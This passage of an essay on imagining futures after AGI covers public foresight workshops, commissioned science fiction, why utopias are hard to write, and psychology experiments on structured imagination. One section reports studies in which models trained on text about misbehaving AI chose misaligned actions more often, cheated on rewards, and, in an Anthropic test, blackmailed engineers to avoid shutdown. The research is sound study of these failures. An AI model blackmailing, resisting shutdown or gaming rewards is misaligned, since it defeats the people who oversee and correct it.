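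Local partners advertised the workshops. The organisers chose participants from the people who registered, aiming to mix each group by gender, age and knowledge of AI, and paid everyone who took part. They sent out reading material in advance and gave the facilitators two hours' training and a detailed guide so that all the tables would run similarly.

The day began with a survey and short talks about AI. Participants then split into groups of four to seven, each with a facilitator, and used AI to make an illustrated greeting card for people at the other workshops. This gave everyone at least some experience with AI. Each group read summaries of local news about AI in education, public services and the arts, including some failed trials, and picked one of these areas.

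Each area came with a question, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The groups wrote direct consequences on sticky notes and placed them in a ring around the question. The next ring held the consequences of those, and groups could continue to a fourth ring. For example, a group might start with a patient AI tutor for every child, which leads parents to stop paying for private lessons. The human tutors then find other work, and the town loses some of the adults who used to notice when a child was unhappy. When ideas began to run out, the facilitator handed out cards with questions about risks from the academic literature.

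Participants voted for the consequences most worth discussing and rated how likely and how serious they were. They then agreed on an aim, which didn't have to involve AI, and listed who would benefit, who might lose and who could act. On one worksheet, the aim was to encourage AI in education while regulating it, and the possible losers included people without internet access. Finally, the groups described the future they wanted, worked backwards to the measures it required, and presented the results to one another. The researchers analysed the worksheets, the facilitators' notes and three surveys taken during the day.

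By the end, between 96 per cent (all but one person in a group of 23) and 100 per cent of those who had discussed generative AI thought it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements and governments or others took suitable measures. Almost any technology would be acceptable under those conditions, so their other answers are more informative. Ullstein and colleagues report that 93 per cent wanted legally binding rules. Participants in Nigeria, Japan and Germany mainly valued generative AI for making things like knowledge and public services easier to get.

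Participants agreed less about facial processing, which Indians and Germans viewed more critically than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese did. Surprisingly, they also differed over whom to trust to make AI safe. Nigerians and Bolivians named the companies that develop it, while people discussing generative AI generally rated an independent regulator highly. A workshop held only in Munich would have missed this. However, groups this small can't establish what Nigerians or Germans in general believe, and Hohendanner and colleagues don't claim they can.

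### Who writes the scenarios

The 59 computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed show how much control participants usually have. In three of the papers, the researchers wrote and evaluated the scenarios alone. The review sorts the other 56 by level of participation:

| Level | What participants can do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose or comment on options | 21 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers created | 13 |
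| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, but with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the whole exercise as equal or senior partners, and decide its outcome | 5 |

At the lowest level of participation, experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers. In the five projects at the highest level, people without professional expertise wrote all the scenarios. In one of these, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed which technology might help them. The Global AI Dialogues would probably count as collaboration, because participants invented the futures but researchers wrote the questions and designed the worksheets.

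This scale measures participants' power over the study. A community can own a project completely and still have no influence on a government or an AI company.

Twelve of the 59 papers were mainly about helping marginalised groups imagine technology, and only one of those twelve focused on AI. In a more recent example, *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026), ten Black girls spent a weekend learning about AI and using it to create speculative stories. The researchers drew on Afrofuturism, a movement that uses science fiction, technology and art to reconsider the history of the African diaspora and imagine its future. They present the girls as creators of futures, and argue against judging young people in computing by technical skill alone. Writing their own stories gave the girls more control than commenting on somebody else's would have. However, the study is about using stories to engage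 Black girls with technology, so it is better evidence about teaching than about the society they would want after AGI. The AI tools may also have made the girls' stories more like the tools' training data.

### What lay people and experts stress

Experts who imagine life after AGI tend to start with large forces. At the July 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies could survive against agents that only copy themselves and consume resources, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* describes a talk about upgrading democratic institutions, for example by giving people AI delegates.

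Lay people more often start with what AI would do for them and their neighbours. The Royal Academy of Engineering (2024) published statements from a public summit held in March 2024, including calls for a "doctor-in-the-pocket", wealth from AI that reaches the whole of society, and global regulation in which the public has a say. For *Particip-AI* (2024), 295 people proposed uses of AI and considered what would happen if developers did or didn't build them. They concentrated on personal life and society rather than business, which is the focus of most developers.

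The public worries about catastrophe as well as everyday matters such as doctors' appointments. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 American adults with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw only a few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and stressed regulation. Moreira and colleagues suspect the influential figures of using regulation to distract attention from making money, but a comparison of views can't establish motives. Some of the gap may come from how the views were collected, since journalists had interviewed the influential figures about their own achievements, while the public used an interactive website.

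Influential women and people of colour often disagreed with women and people of colour among the public, so adding a few influential ones to an expert panel is a poor substitute for asking the public.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes the stronger claim that visions like those in two essays on AGI by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic shut out other futures by never mentioning them. It also argues that the poor people who are supposed to benefit had no part in writing these visions. It cites research in which the public, particularly in the global South, puts more weight on caution, fair distribution and local control. The first point is convincing, but the Nigerians and Bolivians who trusted AI companies show that it is risky to guess what people in poorer countries would say.

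### Does taking part widen the range?

Public workshops have widened the range of things people care about in a future, but have less clearly widened the range of futures they imagine. No participant in the Global AI Dialogues had to decide whether AIs should own property or what to do in a town without jobs. For *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026), a group of officials, industry experts and others placed imagined AI agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. The timeline shows when they expect each product, but not what kind of society they expect it to create.

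Exercises about AGI may not involve the public. *Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact* describes one in which AI ethics researchers proposed and voted on statements about the future of their own conference and field. Lay people could discuss AGI if the question were concrete enough. They could answer "What if nobody in this town needed a job?" without knowing anything about machine learning, and the rings of sticky notes would work just as well.

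However, the way organisers frame a question can shape the answer. All three questions about generative AI in the Global AI Dialogues assumed that people had already adopted it, so the groups spent much of the day discussing a world where that decision had been made. The risk cards may also have led participants to repeat concerns from the academic literature. Facilitators held the cards back until the brainstorming slowed down, so researchers could check this by comparing the notes written before and after the cards were introduced. In a UK government study of skills, participants found AI tools easy to use, while only 21 per cent of the public in another part of the research felt confident using AI in daily life. The study attributes the gap to a different framing of "skills".

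Self-selection is harder to fix. If a fifth of a city's residents are enthusiastic about AI and are five times as likely as everyone else to register for a workshop, they will make up about 56 per cent of registrants. Choosing participants by age and gender won't correct this if enthusiasts are spread evenly across both, although choosing by knowledge of AI may help a little. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) instead worked with community researchers who already knew people that AI studies often miss and could bring them together in familiar places.

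Another option is to have many people write scenarios separately, as in Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger's *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news. Confident participants can't dominate the others, and researchers can compare groups more easily. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) uses this method to compare citizens with legal professionals in the EU and the US. But people writing alone have nobody to point out consequences they missed, such as a free AI tutor putting a neighbour out of work. Both studies also deal with near-term AI rather than AGI.

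Even a workshop free of these problems may change nothing. The People's Panel on AI spent four days in London hearing experts and deliberating, and according to Connected by Data (2024) it produced seven recommendations, but it could not oblige anyone to adopt them. Tech Policy Press complains that reports on AI often pay lip service to public engagement, and warns that companies could co-opt the dialogues they fund. Ullstein and colleagues asked 61 policymakers and advisers beforehand what they wanted to know from the public, but don't describe any government that had promised to respond.

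The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, uses the public's views more directly. Every two months it consults people from more than 70 countries, and Agnew, its research director, explains that it evaluates AI models against their views. A developer could see how far its model departs from what people said they wanted, though it could also ignore the score. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* promises further consultation and then a report developing the best proposals from a workshop on two futures. A ministry could go further by promising, before a workshop starts, to answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for those it rejects.

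## Fiction as foresight, and why AI utopias are hard to write

At workshops, members of the public invent a future in a few hours and hand it to researchers. Some companies and governments have instead asked novelists who invent futures for a living to think about technology for them.

### Stories written to order

Around 2010 Brian David Johnson, then a futurist at the chipmaker Intel, promoted a method called science-fiction prototyping. Chips take years to design, so Intel wanted an idea of how people would live with computers well before anyone could ask them. Johnson's method has five steps:

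1. Choose a technology and build a world around it.
2. Bring the technology into the characters' lives.
3. Follow its effects on them.
4. Let those effects force somebody to change.
5. Ask what the story has taught you.

Suppose the French town pays its computing dividend through a phone that recognises the owner's face. Inès's grandmother has a stroke, and the phone no longer recognises her. A neighbour starts collecting her money for a fee, and soon does the same for half the street. The designers learn that their system needs a safe way for one person to act for another, which a list of technical requirements might have missed.

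Between 2020 and 2023, the French armed forces' Red Team Défense had about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. In one published scenario, people live inside personalised versions of reality, and soldiers struggle to evacuate a city whose residents don't all perceive the same emergency. The scenario resembles *Hall of Mirrors*, but with an army involved. The armed forces ministry kept some of the other scenarios secret.

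*AI 2041* (2021) was written for the general reader. Chen Qiufan, a novelist, wrote ten stories set in different countries, and Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned investor, followed each with an essay on the technology. The last story, set in Australia, comes closest to depicting life after AGI. Energy and basic goods are so cheap that everyone's needs are met, and a second currency rewards people for helping their community. But Lee thought AGI unlikely by 2041, so even this story depicts abundance without AGI. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes Chen's view that science fiction can "spark empathy and deep thinking within its reader".

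There is little public evidence that any of this worked. If a story changes the design of a chip, there is little record of it, and outsiders can't compare secret scenarios with secret plans. Nobody seems to have given one group of officers a story and another group a plain memo with the same content, to see which group planned better. In *The Workflow as Medium*, Ackerman (2025) describes in detail how he made two graphic novellas with the help of AI. One is about a kindly AI that runs a city and gradually reduces its citizens' freedom, and the other is about voting systems in which AIs begin to collude. Each splits into two possible futures. He openly leaves the question of whether the novellas affect readers to future work.

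### Hits and misses

People who commission fiction often say it has a good record of predicting technology. Peter Diamandis, who launched the Future Vision XPRIZE for hopeful films, goes further. In Existential Hope's *AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way*, he claims that engineers invented most of the technology around us because they had seen it in a film or read about it in a book. His examples are AI, robotics, mobile phones, tablets and flying cars.

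The last example is strange, since very few people have a flying car. The others are correct predictions, but a list of correct predictions can't show how good science fiction is at prediction. If writers described 1,000 inventions in a century and engineers built 50 of them, a book about those 50 would make the writers look prophetic, although they had been wrong 95 per cent of the time. *The Jetsons*, the American cartoon from the 1960s, gave an ordinary family a robot maid, video calls and a flying car, and only the video calls have become common. A fair test would also count the inventions that fiction failed to predict.

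Diamandis also makes a claim about causes, which even a perfect record of prediction would not prove. The inconvenience of a telephone cord is enough to show people why a cordless phone would be useful. To show that a film made the difference, a historian would have to find engineers who changed direction after seeing it.

Fiction has influenced how people talk about AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, notes that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which she finds "slightly terrifying". Asimov's fictional robots must obey these laws, one of which forbids them to harm a human being. He designed the laws to fail in ways that gave him decades of plots, so they would be a poor safety measure for a military planner to borrow.

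### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) is the best-known study of what stories about AI contain. It surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs.

| What AI might provide | Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Immortality | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
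| Freedom from work | Ease | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Whatever people desire | Gratification | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Power over others | Dominance | Uprising: AI turns on its makers |

Control connects the two halves of each pair. For example, a machine that does all your work is a comfort until you lose control of it and it becomes a threat. The scheme fits the worlds in earlier sections quite well. *To Light* is mostly about immortality, and *The Age of Em* shows human workers becoming obsolete. The race ending of *AI 2027* offers ease and gratification for a year or so before the uprising.

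These hopes and fears are old. The Royal Society, which drew on four workshops about AI narratives in 2017 and 2018, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*. Because each of the four pairs contains one hope and one fear, they can't show whether fear is more common. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the 300 works were mainly hopeful.

Many people are sure that fiction about AI is mostly dystopian. The anthropologist Beth Singler told the University of Cambridge that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia". Diamandis, in his interview with Observer, complained about "all the films" from Hollywood in the past couple of decades. Neither gave a count, and "all" is wrong, because the robots in *Interstellar* and *Big Hero 6* are loyal and lovable. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* names *The Jetsons* and *Star Trek* as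 exceptions in a century whose fiction was mostly too bitter for utopia, but that is a critic's judgement.

The claim that dystopias dominate fiction about AI is plausible and fits most people's experience of the cinema, but the evidence for it is still an impression. A proper count would be difficult because the same film can be classified in different ways. In *WALL-E*, a kind robot lives on a ruined earth and helps people defeat a ship's computer that stops them from going home. The film has both good and bad machines, and a researcher would probably classify it as dystopian based on its society but hopeful based on its ending.

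### Why good worlds read badly

The easiest explanation for the shortage of utopias is that stories need trouble. Ursula Le Guin used this idea in a 1973 short story. Her narrator describes a joyful city, suspects that the reader doesn't believe in it, and adds a child locked in a cellar, whose misery somehow keeps everyone else happy. The addition makes the city much more convincing. In *To Light*, Yass made the trouble come from the few people who refuse immortality.

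But utopias can be unappealing even without a plot. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky discusses an encyclopedia's summary of *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. He admits that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

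George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), thought utopias were hard to write because we imagine happiness as relief. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. The relief makes him happy only until the contrast with the pain fades, but a utopia tries to make that happiness last for ever. Orwell's example of convincing happiness was the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens, which works because the family is usually hungry.

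His theory also explains why ideas of paradise keep changing. Overworked peasants imagined endless rest, and medieval poets loved spring because it brought fresh meat and milk after months of salt pork. On this view, a utopia is mainly a record of its author's complaints. The same seems true of hopeful worlds with AI, where diseases have cures and people no longer have to work for a boss they dislike.

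Orwell concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and should not try to predict the future in detail. The Future of Life Institute asked its entrants to do nearly the opposite. Orwell's conclusion is too strong, because a cure can be worth having even if it makes a dull story. He himself wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculosis would be unthinkable, and somebody has to describe that goal in enough detail to know which drugs to buy.

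Karnofsky accepts that utopias sound dull and adds two more faults. They sound homogeneous, because an author who describes one way of life seems to impose it on everybody, and they sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they could hardly name. Adding detail worsens these problems, and it makes a world less popular for much the same reason that it makes a forecast less likely. If a worldbuild fixes ten features of daily life, and each appeals to 80 per cent of readers independently of the others, only about 11 per cent will like all ten.

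He also tested some descriptions on several hundred people, and none averaged as much as 4 out of 5. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone, and everyone could afford whatever they wanted. A utopia built around government scored very badly, although most of the respondents were on the political left. The poll is weak evidence that freedom itself appealed to people, because the winning text also stipulated that everyone felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships. That text also gave readers very little to picture. Karnofsky sees this as a dilemma for authors, since a utopia that leaves people free gives readers nothing to imagine, and one that shows a specific way of life puts most of them off.

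Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009 that a much better world ought to frighten us. A commenter on the institute's contest made the same point in saying that the present would have frightened Benjamin Franklin. Yudkowsky suggested that writers try for a "weirdtopia", a world that seems wrong at first and better after some thought.

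He is probably right that a world with nothing disturbing in it hasn't changed enough, but bad worlds are disturbing too, so this doesn't help much in judging a particular one. *Brave New World* would frighten Franklin at least as much as the present would, and the people in it say they are happy.

These explanations concern the difficulty of describing a utopia, but Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up a problem with living in one. Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology is close to its limits and society is well run. People first lose their jobs, which he calls shallow redundancy, but they could fill the time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. In deep redundancy, those activities lose their practical point too. A pill keeps you fitter than running would, a machine can give you knowledge without study, and a robot might even be better at bringing up your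 child.

Bostrom still thinks life there could be very good. People could have far more pleasure and much richer experiences, and they could do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes, as golfers do when they agree to hit a ball into a hole with a club rather than carry it there. Some purposes would remain without anyone having to create them, such as keeping a promise to a friend, which a machine can't do for you.

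Chess is evidence for his view. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still play as much as ever. But most chess players are needed elsewhere in their lives, and it is harder to guess how they would feel if computers were better than people at everything.

### The Culture as a test case

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) are probably the fullest attempt at a utopia run by superintelligence. The Culture has no money and hardly any laws. Its people live for centuries, change sex when they like and have glands that release drugs on demand. Vast machine intelligences called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds where people live. The Culture is close to Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator scenario, except that it has many Minds in charge and they seldom give orders.

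Karnofsky counts these books and *Star Trek* as today's most successful utopian visions, but notes that most of the action comes from encounters with hostile civilisations. This is true of the best-known novels. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies. In *The Player of Games*, a bored master of board games travels to a cruel empire, and the Culture looks wonderful by the time he gets home. So the books support the view that stories need trouble. They also support Orwell, since the empire makes the Culture appealing by contrast, as hunger does for the Cratchits' Christmas.

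The Culture has less of a problem with sameness. Groups that disagree with it can leave, and some do, so Banks can offer the appeal of free choice and still describe the society in detail. He also had about ten books to show different kinds of people, while entrants in the 2022 contest had two short stories. Strangeness doesn't seem to have hurt him either, though space opera readers presumably like strange things more than the average voter does.

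The books struggle with purpose. In his post *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complained that the Minds make every decision that matters, so humans are no longer the main characters in their own civilisation. Banks knew this, and wrote in *Consider Phlebas* that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". Its answer is to meddle in other societies for their own good, but only a tiny proportion of its citizens can take part. In *Look to Windward*, some of the people who stay at home go rafting on lava, and a few do it without a backup of their minds so that they are in real danger.

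Banks never had to explain how the Minds came to be kind. He stipulated that they were safe, as the institute's contest did for AGI. The novels are good evidence that many readers can like a world where machines are in charge, but they don't show how to reach one.

### What frightening stories do to readers

There is little evidence that stories change people's views of AI. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears. Only two of the eight, easier lives and longer lives, made people more excited than worried. The other two hopes did not, so more hopeful stories may not reassure the public. But a survey like this can't show whether people's worries come from films, the news or their own thinking.

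It is also not clear that frightening stories do harm. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but says that fiction also opens these fears to public debate. That debate may dispel unfounded fears and lead people to consider others that had sounded absurd. This seems plausible, but it probably depends on whether people discuss the stories or just remember the frightening machines in them.

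Another concern is who writes the stories. Singler says that young white men write most AI narratives, for readers like themselves, and that this directly influences researchers and their work. If so, the stories' effect on a few thousand researchers might matter more than their effect on millions of filmgoers. Asking researchers about this influence would be fairly easy, although people are not very good at knowing where their ideas came from.

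### What they do to models

AI systems also learn from stories. A language model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, called its pretraining data, some of which is about AI. When someone later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that it should act like the AIs it has read about. If most of those AIs lie and seize power, stories written as warnings could help cause the behavior they warn about.

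Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters), changing only the training text about AI. For two versions, they added documents generated by other models, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the two versions' training text. The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based one scenario on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor.

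The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered the same situations as the first set of questions, and the second set was new.

| What the model read | Situations in the extra documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
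| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI did make the models worse, since the version trained on little of it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But the extra bad examples had only a small effect, and none in new situations. The 51 per cent rate of misaligned choices is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The good examples had a much larger effect.

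Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and safe, which is called post-training. After Tice and colleagues post-trained their models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

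These results don't isolate the effect of science fiction. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and it removed general discussion of AI, such as news and technical writing, along with novels about evil machines like HAL 9000. Tice and colleagues tested hopeful fiction separately by rewriting old books to include a steadfast AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, had an artificial companion on his travels. These stories helped much less than the plain documents. This may be because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, or because the plain documents were much more like the test.

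The experiment has other limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, and their post-training was simpler than the large companies'. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

An earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that this last point matters. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that said Anthropic's model Claude often cheats to get a high score, but didn't show how to cheat. In the largest model, cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while documents that said Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, but some milder ones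 remained. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

In May 2026 Anthropic connected the idea to a real failure. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of runs of one fictional test. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had reverted from its trained character to an older one.

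They then trained a model on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misconduct significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These results look more favourable to fiction than the Huckleberry Finn result, but Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and wrote the stories around specific principles.

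Public versions of the claim soon went beyond the evidence. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which would include worried essays and news reports as well as novels. Existential Hope announced that "AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood." The good stories do seem to have helped, but that doesn't show that dystopian fiction caused the blackmail. To show that, somebody would have to remove only the fiction from the training data and see whether the blackmail stopped.

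Other kinds of training examples also reduced misconduct more efficiently than stories. On a related set of tests, Kutasov and colleagues cut misconduct from 22 to about 1 per cent with roughly 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests themselves. They matched that result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical dilemma. Examples in which an AI only declined to misbehave reduced misconduct much less than examples in which it also explained its reasons.

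This evidence gives little reason to ask novelists to stop writing frightening stories about AI. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and many of the good examples showed an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it.

Diamandis hopes the films from his prize will help retrain AI. Ten thousand trailers with 450-word scripts would come to about 6 million tokens, less than half of what Anthropic used in its small test. Most of those words would presumably be about people enjoying the future. On the present evidence, a dull memo about an AI that lets someone switch it off, and explains why, would probably improve a model's behavior more than these scripts would.

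## Experiments on why imagined worlds stay familiar

Novelists, contest entrants and members of the public have very different training, but they all tend to imagine new things by altering something they already know. Much of the evidence comes from asking people to draw aliens.

### Aliens with two eyes

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward reported experiments in which people imagined, drew and described animals from a distant planet. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, which used a version of the task in Russia and the United Arab Emirates, quotes his conclusion that most of the creatures had "bilateral symmetry, sensory receptors, and appendages", like animals on Earth. Ward called this tendency structured imagination and also found it in the work of science-fiction authors.

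Telling people to be more original doesn't help much. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) had 105 college students invent extraterrestrials under three conditions. Even students told to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals kept many of the usual features.

Ward's explanation is that people take the path of least resistance, recalling a particular animal, such as a dog, and changing some details. When he and his colleagues later asked 71 students what had influenced their drawings, 45 named particular Earth animals, and the students borrowed most from the animals that come to mind most easily. About a fifth of the answers mentioned other influences, such as science fiction.

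Skilled people also stay close to the familiar when they imagine new things. In *How to Build a Hybrid*, art and design students were given pairs of words for familiar objects and drew a combination of each pair. Their 356 hybrids largely followed three general rules for fitting two things together.

In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell (2019) set a similar task for 34 students in an English writing class in Japan, and 25 finished it. Of the creatures they invented, 88 per cent had eyes and 72 per cent had legs. A fifth of the creatures had an unusual shape, including one based on a chocolate bar, which still had eyes, arms and legs. However, the instructions told students to describe the creature's sense organs and appendages, so they were likely to include them anyway.

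*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* criticises the research in general because a word like "animal" already suggests eyes and legs. Its experimenters used abstract shapes instead. A scenario exercise could easily have the same problem, since an organiser who asks how "the economy" works in 2045 has already suggested prices and jobs.

Another limit is that nobody knows what animals on other planets look like. Eyes are useful wherever there is light, so real aliens might well have them. The drawings therefore can't show that people's ideas about aliens are wrong, only where those ideas come from.

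### People who think they have finished changing

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 completed a short personality questionnaire. Some then completed it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time.

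The researchers compared how much change people of one age predicted with how much change people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger group generally predicted less change than the older group reported. The researchers found the same gap when they asked 2,717 people about their values and 7,130 people about preferences such as their favourite food, their hobby and their best friend.

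They also asked 170 people how much they would pay to see a band in concert. One group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while the other would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play in the coming week.

Quoidbach and his colleagues suggest two causes, though their data can't confirm either. People like themselves as they are, and may not want to think about becoming someone else. They also find future changes hard to imagine, and may take that difficulty as a sign that the changes are unlikely. If the second explanation is right, it probably applies to societies as well, since a new institution is at least as hard to imagine as a new hobby.

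Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and his colleagues had a partial answer in data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52, the French viewers' memories 0.51 and their predictions 0.65. The memories therefore looked accurate, and the predictions looked like underestimates of change.

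But the two groups took different tests in different countries. People also answer the same questions slightly differently nine years apart even if they haven't changed, which makes the actual change look larger than it was.

Studies that follow the same people over time give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* followed 155 young adults for a year and another 203 for four months. On average, participants underestimated how much they changed, both when predicting it and when remembering it, and they were especially bad at foreseeing changes for the worse.

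Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, looked at 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. At the second, people gave an average rating of 7.98 and predicted an average of 8.20 in ten years' time, but the average at the third was 7.94. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion doesn't hold for life satisfaction, because most people were either accurate (38 per cent) or expected too much change (26 per cent). Yet among those who were wrong, more people expected too little change (36 per cent) than too much. The original researchers replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020).

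Some of the predictions may also be sensible. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but expected no further change. That roughly matches research on how these traits develop with age.

A person's hobbies are very different from the future of a society. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted in SciTechDaily, says people hold this belief only about themselves. If so, we could learn little from it about how they imagine other people in 2045.

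More recent evidence suggests that people can misjudge others too. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. In records of 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as characteristics like income and life satisfaction, and often more. But none of these studies covered beliefs about governments, companies or families, so applying their findings to imagined worlds is a guess, though a reasonable one.

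### What people in 1900 expected of 2000

Old depictions of the future are closer to the subject, and we can compare them with what happened. In *Looking Backward* (1888), by the American novelist Edward Bellamy, a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The nation owns all industry, everybody has an equal income, and people buy things with a card that gives them credit at public stores. They eat in public dining halls and have hardly any housework.

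Other things have changed much less. Everybody has to work until 45, because Bellamy didn't expect machines to replace many people. Live musicians play around the clock to supply homes with music by telephone, although Edison had invented the phonograph in 1877. Women have their own incomes and careers, but they serve in a separate workforce with lighter duties. The doctor who takes the hero in does most of the explaining, and his daughter loves shopping and is the hero's love interest.

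Between 1899 and 1910, French artists including Jean-Marc Côté drew dozens of picture cards imagining the year 2000. In the cards, postmen fly from house to house, and firemen have wings. A schoolmaster feeds books into a machine that sends their contents by wire into the heads of boys sitting in rows. A maid in uniform polishes the floor with an electric machine. By 2000, very few French homes had a maid, though many had electric cleaning machines.

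The habit is much older than that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that early stories about other planets mostly reproduced life on Earth with minor changes. In a 1662 novel, Cyrano de Bergerac's hero finds a world of intelligent birds inside the sun, and they put him on trial. In a 1757 story, the people on the moon are made of metal, and their surgeons are plumbers.

People keep repeating these examples partly because they are entertaining, so they don't show how common the mistake was. Albert Robida's novel *The Twentieth Century* (1883) has Frenchwomen of the 1950s voting and working as lawyers and journalists, and Frenchwomen did win the vote in 1944. Bellamy also made the opposite mistake about property by imagining that America would nationalise its industry, which it never did.

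### Five forms of the bias

In scenarios about life after AGI, a bias towards the familiar can take at least five forms. The examples here are invented.

| Form | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One big change | Adds AGI and leaves the rest of society alone | Nobody in town has had a job for years, but everyone still looks forward to Friday |
| Human leads | Has people make every decision that matters, even where machines would decide better | Two presidents settle a treaty overnight while their superintelligences take notes |
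| Today's institutions | Keeps present states, companies and jobs without giving a reason | In 2070 a high-street bank manager turns down a loan for a city on Mars |
| Person or tool | Treats AI as a human character or as an appliance | An AI accountant is lonely, wants promotion and can work in only one office at a time |
| Frozen date | Lets change run up to the year in the story and then stop | A couple take out a 30-year mortgage in 2045, a year after robots cut the cost of building by 90 per cent |

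Authors sometimes deliberately make just one big change, as the Future of Life Institute did for its 2022 contest. Scientists also hold other things constant to see the effect of one change, but AGI would itself change trade, armies and elections.

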